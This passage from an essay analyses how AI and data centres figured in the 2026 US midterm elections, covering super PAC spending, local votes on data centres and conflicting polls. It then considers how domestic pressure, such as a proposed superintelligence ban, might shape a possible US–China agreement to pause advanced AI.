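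AI and cryptocurrency groups also look less successful when measured by money instead of seats. White's *Election results* compares their spending in primaries with the results. They got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money supported the winning side. The groups probably spend most where the result is uncertain, and a count of seats gives an expensive defeat no more weight than a cheap one.

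Backing a sure winner can still make sense for a donor that wants access to a legislator. But in 2026, donors' support did not reliably lead politicians to agree with them. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". However, blocking a law takes less influence than passing one, so a donor that wants Congress to do nothing needs fewer allies there.

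Most of the ads also contained little about AI. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, copying a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes how, by June, both networks were running ads about loyalty to Trump or standing up to drug companies. A candidate who wins after such a campaign has no particular mandate on AI, let alone for an agreement with China.

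### Votes against data centres

In local ballot measures on 3 November, the side that wanted to restrict data centres won almost every time. Mills (2026) reports 40 wins out of 41 in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, while Lundry (2026), who built a tracker of the measures, counts 46 out of 47 in *Data Center Doldrums*.

| | Mills | Lundry |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions that voters approved | 27 | 33 |
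| Restrictions that voters rejected | 1 | 1 |
| Proposals to allow data centres that voters rejected | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 41 | 47 |

The difference is six restrictions that only Lundry includes. His list contains some rules that don't mention data centres, such as a requirement for a public vote on large developments, so a wider definition probably explains most of the gap. *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, in Tom's Hardware, gives totals of 45 and 46 from before the counting ended. NDTV Profit's figure of 43 cities may count places instead of measures, since one Ohio city voted on four measures. Whichever total is right, restrictions won about 98 percent of the time.

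The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. Lundry found that the restrictive side did better the more clearly a measure concerned an actual data centre. It averaged 79 percent in votes on specific projects but 51 percent in votes on general procedural rules.

People object to data centres for many reasons, and AI itself is rarely the main one. In a national survey of registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their chief worry about data centres, and 15 percent named harm from AI. In another survey, 1,000 adults were asked to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28 percent mentioned the environment and 13 percent a general distrust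 of AI and its industry. Even the answers about AI could refer to lost jobs or surveillance, so the share who were thinking of a catastrophe must be smaller still.

Many opponents mainly want the data centre to be somewhere else. In a New Jersey poll, people split evenly, 40 percent to 40, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 65 percent opposed them in their own town. A town's refusal does not necessarily slow AI down, because the developer can build in the next county. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, with a total capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Many of the new measures are also limited. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that some apply only to sites above 25 megawatts and others only for 180 days.

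### How much AI influenced the vote

In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor. Voters could say this about several subjects, and more of them said it about government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent).

Other polls produced much lower numbers because they asked different questions.

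| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were a crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of the sample | Candidates' positions on data centres mattered "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of the sample | Candidates' positions on data centres had any influence | 33% |
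| TrueDot, whole sample | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI was what drove the vote | 1% |

TrueDot split its sample at random and asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. The share who reported an influence was 24 points lower in the second half. OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and Cygnal is a Republican firm, so their low figures deserve some suspicion. But OpenAI's funding cannot explain the gap between the two halves, because both answered the same survey in the same week.

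The results are consistent if most voters gave AI some weight but almost none put it first. That is enough to make politicians want a position on AI, but it gives them much less reason to take political risks for a treaty, since voters' main complaint is about utility bills, which a state regulator could reduce. None of these figures measures support for an agreement with China.

There is weaker evidence that the election made competition with China less useful as an argument. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the message that America must "beat China" in AI "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it. If other Republicans share her view, they may fear an international agreement on AI less. But Joynes was explaining a heavy defeat that had many causes, and voters who ignore a slogan about beating China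 may still dislike a concession to it.

### From local anger to international demands

So far, the winners have mostly promised domestic rules. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Valerie Foushee, another of its candidates, promised rules for chatbots and federal standards for transparency. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did raise severe risk on election night, when he accused technology executives of warning of human extinction while building bunkers, but this was a criticism of the executives rather than a call for a treaty.

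Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to develop AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to exist. According to the sponsors' announcement, republished by the Orlando Advocate, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

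That clause would give American diplomacy a goal, but it could not make a president negotiate or determine what he offered. The rest of the bill would also affect negotiations, because the announcement describes a pause that starts at once, without waiting for China. That would show that the United States was serious, but in Gan's model a lone pause uses up the leader's advantage, so the United States would give up something it could have traded. A pause that took effect only when China adopted a matching one would work more like an assurance contract.

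The bill is unlikely to become law soon. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control the House. Casar, who leads its progressive members, called the election an "early tremor" of a much larger change. But Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump could also veto the bill.

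In Britain, the Labour politician Alex Sobel has proposed a bill on superintelligence, and the campaign group ControlAI lobbies MPs and peers. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Another campaign, Humans in Control, aims for a verifiable international agreement. This pressure comes more from inside parliament than from elections. A politician risks little by signing, and a backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without the government's help. There is no sign that British ministers have adopted the bill or made a pause their aim in talks with other countries.

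Switzerland has moved further, though on a smaller question. Members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They also wanted more money for the summit and an explicit goal of results that others could check. Gerhard Andrey, a Green, called extreme risks especially urgent, while Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party stressed automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The government had planned to emphasise innovation and trustworthy AI, but by November it supported a motion for a more ambitious summit.

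That is the clearest case of a government changing its position on international AI policy after domestic pressure. Its importance is limited because the change is to what a host wants to discuss, and no other government has to agree to it. Also, the pressure came from legislators in different parties who already agreed with one another, and there was no election campaign on the subject.

No government is known to have changed its position in negotiations over AI limits because of voters. The United States agreed to its dialogue with China in September, before the midterms. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" 17 days after the election, but he had rejected global regulation only the day before. He had become more combative about data centres, threatening after the defeat to penalise American companies that built them abroad. The election could have influenced his remark about guardrails, but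 so could the summer's incidents, the autumn's technology outages or his meeting with Xi.

### A presidential campaign

A presidential election would put foreign policy more directly before voters than a congressional race would. Two people who know Brad Carson's plans told McHugh that he is likely to run for president in 2028, as donors have urged, but one of them stressed that he had not made a final decision. Carson is a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, so he could speak with some authority about military AI and China.

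Even a losing candidate could make rivals answer a specific question, such as whether they would accept inspections of American data centres if China did the same. Carson would not need to start a party, because he could run in the Democratic primaries. He would need a great deal of money to become well known, and it would probably come from his supporters, many of whom have connections to Anthropic. This is awkward because Politico's polling found that Americans hardly distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies. Democratic primary voters may also hold it against him that his organisation spent millions on Republican candidates in 2026.

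Carson's supporters are betting that AI will become the dominant political issue by 2028. If voters still care mainly about electricity bills, he may find it easier to campaign against data centres than for an agreement with China. In that case, a good result would be weak evidence of support for the agreement.

### What a mandate in America can change in China

In Putnam's two-level game, a change of opinion at home can let a government accept a wider range of deals. Suppose China would allow inspections of its data centres only if the United States relaxed its chip export controls, and that American offers are rated from 0 (keep every control) to 10 (remove them all). If China would accept nothing below 6 and Congress nothing above 4, no deal is possible. An election that raised Congress's limit to 7 would make offers of 6 and 7 acceptable to both. But if China's leaders would not admit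 inspectors even for a 10, the election would not make a deal possible.

The 2026 vote may have made Americans more willing to restrain their own companies without making them more willing to offer China concessions. Chris Stewart, Carson's Republican co-founder at Public First, lists "keeping our most advanced technology out of the hands of adversaries like China" among the group's aims. Leading the Future also talks about winning the race against China. A Congress that both networks helped to elect could therefore tighten AI rules and chip controls together. The rules would make it easier for Washington to approve a joint pause, but the chip controls would make one less attractive to Beijing.

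American voters have no comparable influence over the Chinese government. China's leaders have to consider the Communist Party, the armed forces, ministries and large companies, but a campaign for a pause cannot help vote them out of office. Hawks in Washington can therefore argue that democratic pressure will restrain only the United States.

The best reply is that China's choice depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. In the stag hunt with the earlier payoffs, each country should pause if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If an American law raised China's estimate from 50 to 80 percent, pausing would be worth 3.2 to China and racing 2.8, so China would do better to pause even without pressure from its own voters. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing would still be worth 3.2 after the same law, but racing would be worth 4.4. China would therefore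 race while the United States paused, unless the agreement also penalized cheating enough to outweigh the gain.

China's public statements fit the more hopeful case. Xi has called for international cooperation and human control of AI, and his government has called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance. The two countries' leaders had already discussed AI safety in Beijing in May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

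These statements are weak evidence of what China would do, because a country that hoped to catch up while its rival paused would say the same things. China has not publicly promised to pause if the United States does, and it still resists intrusive inspections. Allowing even limited inspections would be better evidence, because China would be giving up something it values.

An American offer also has to survive the next election. Trump remains president until January 2029 regardless of the midterm results, and a successor who agreed to a pause could lose office four years later to someone who opposed it. Support from both parties would make the offer more believable. In a CBS News exit poll, 62 percent of Republicans and 87 percent of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community, but it is unknown whether voters in both parties would also support a pause with China. Pollsters could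 find out before 2028 by asking voters about a specific deal, including the inspections and chip sales it would require.
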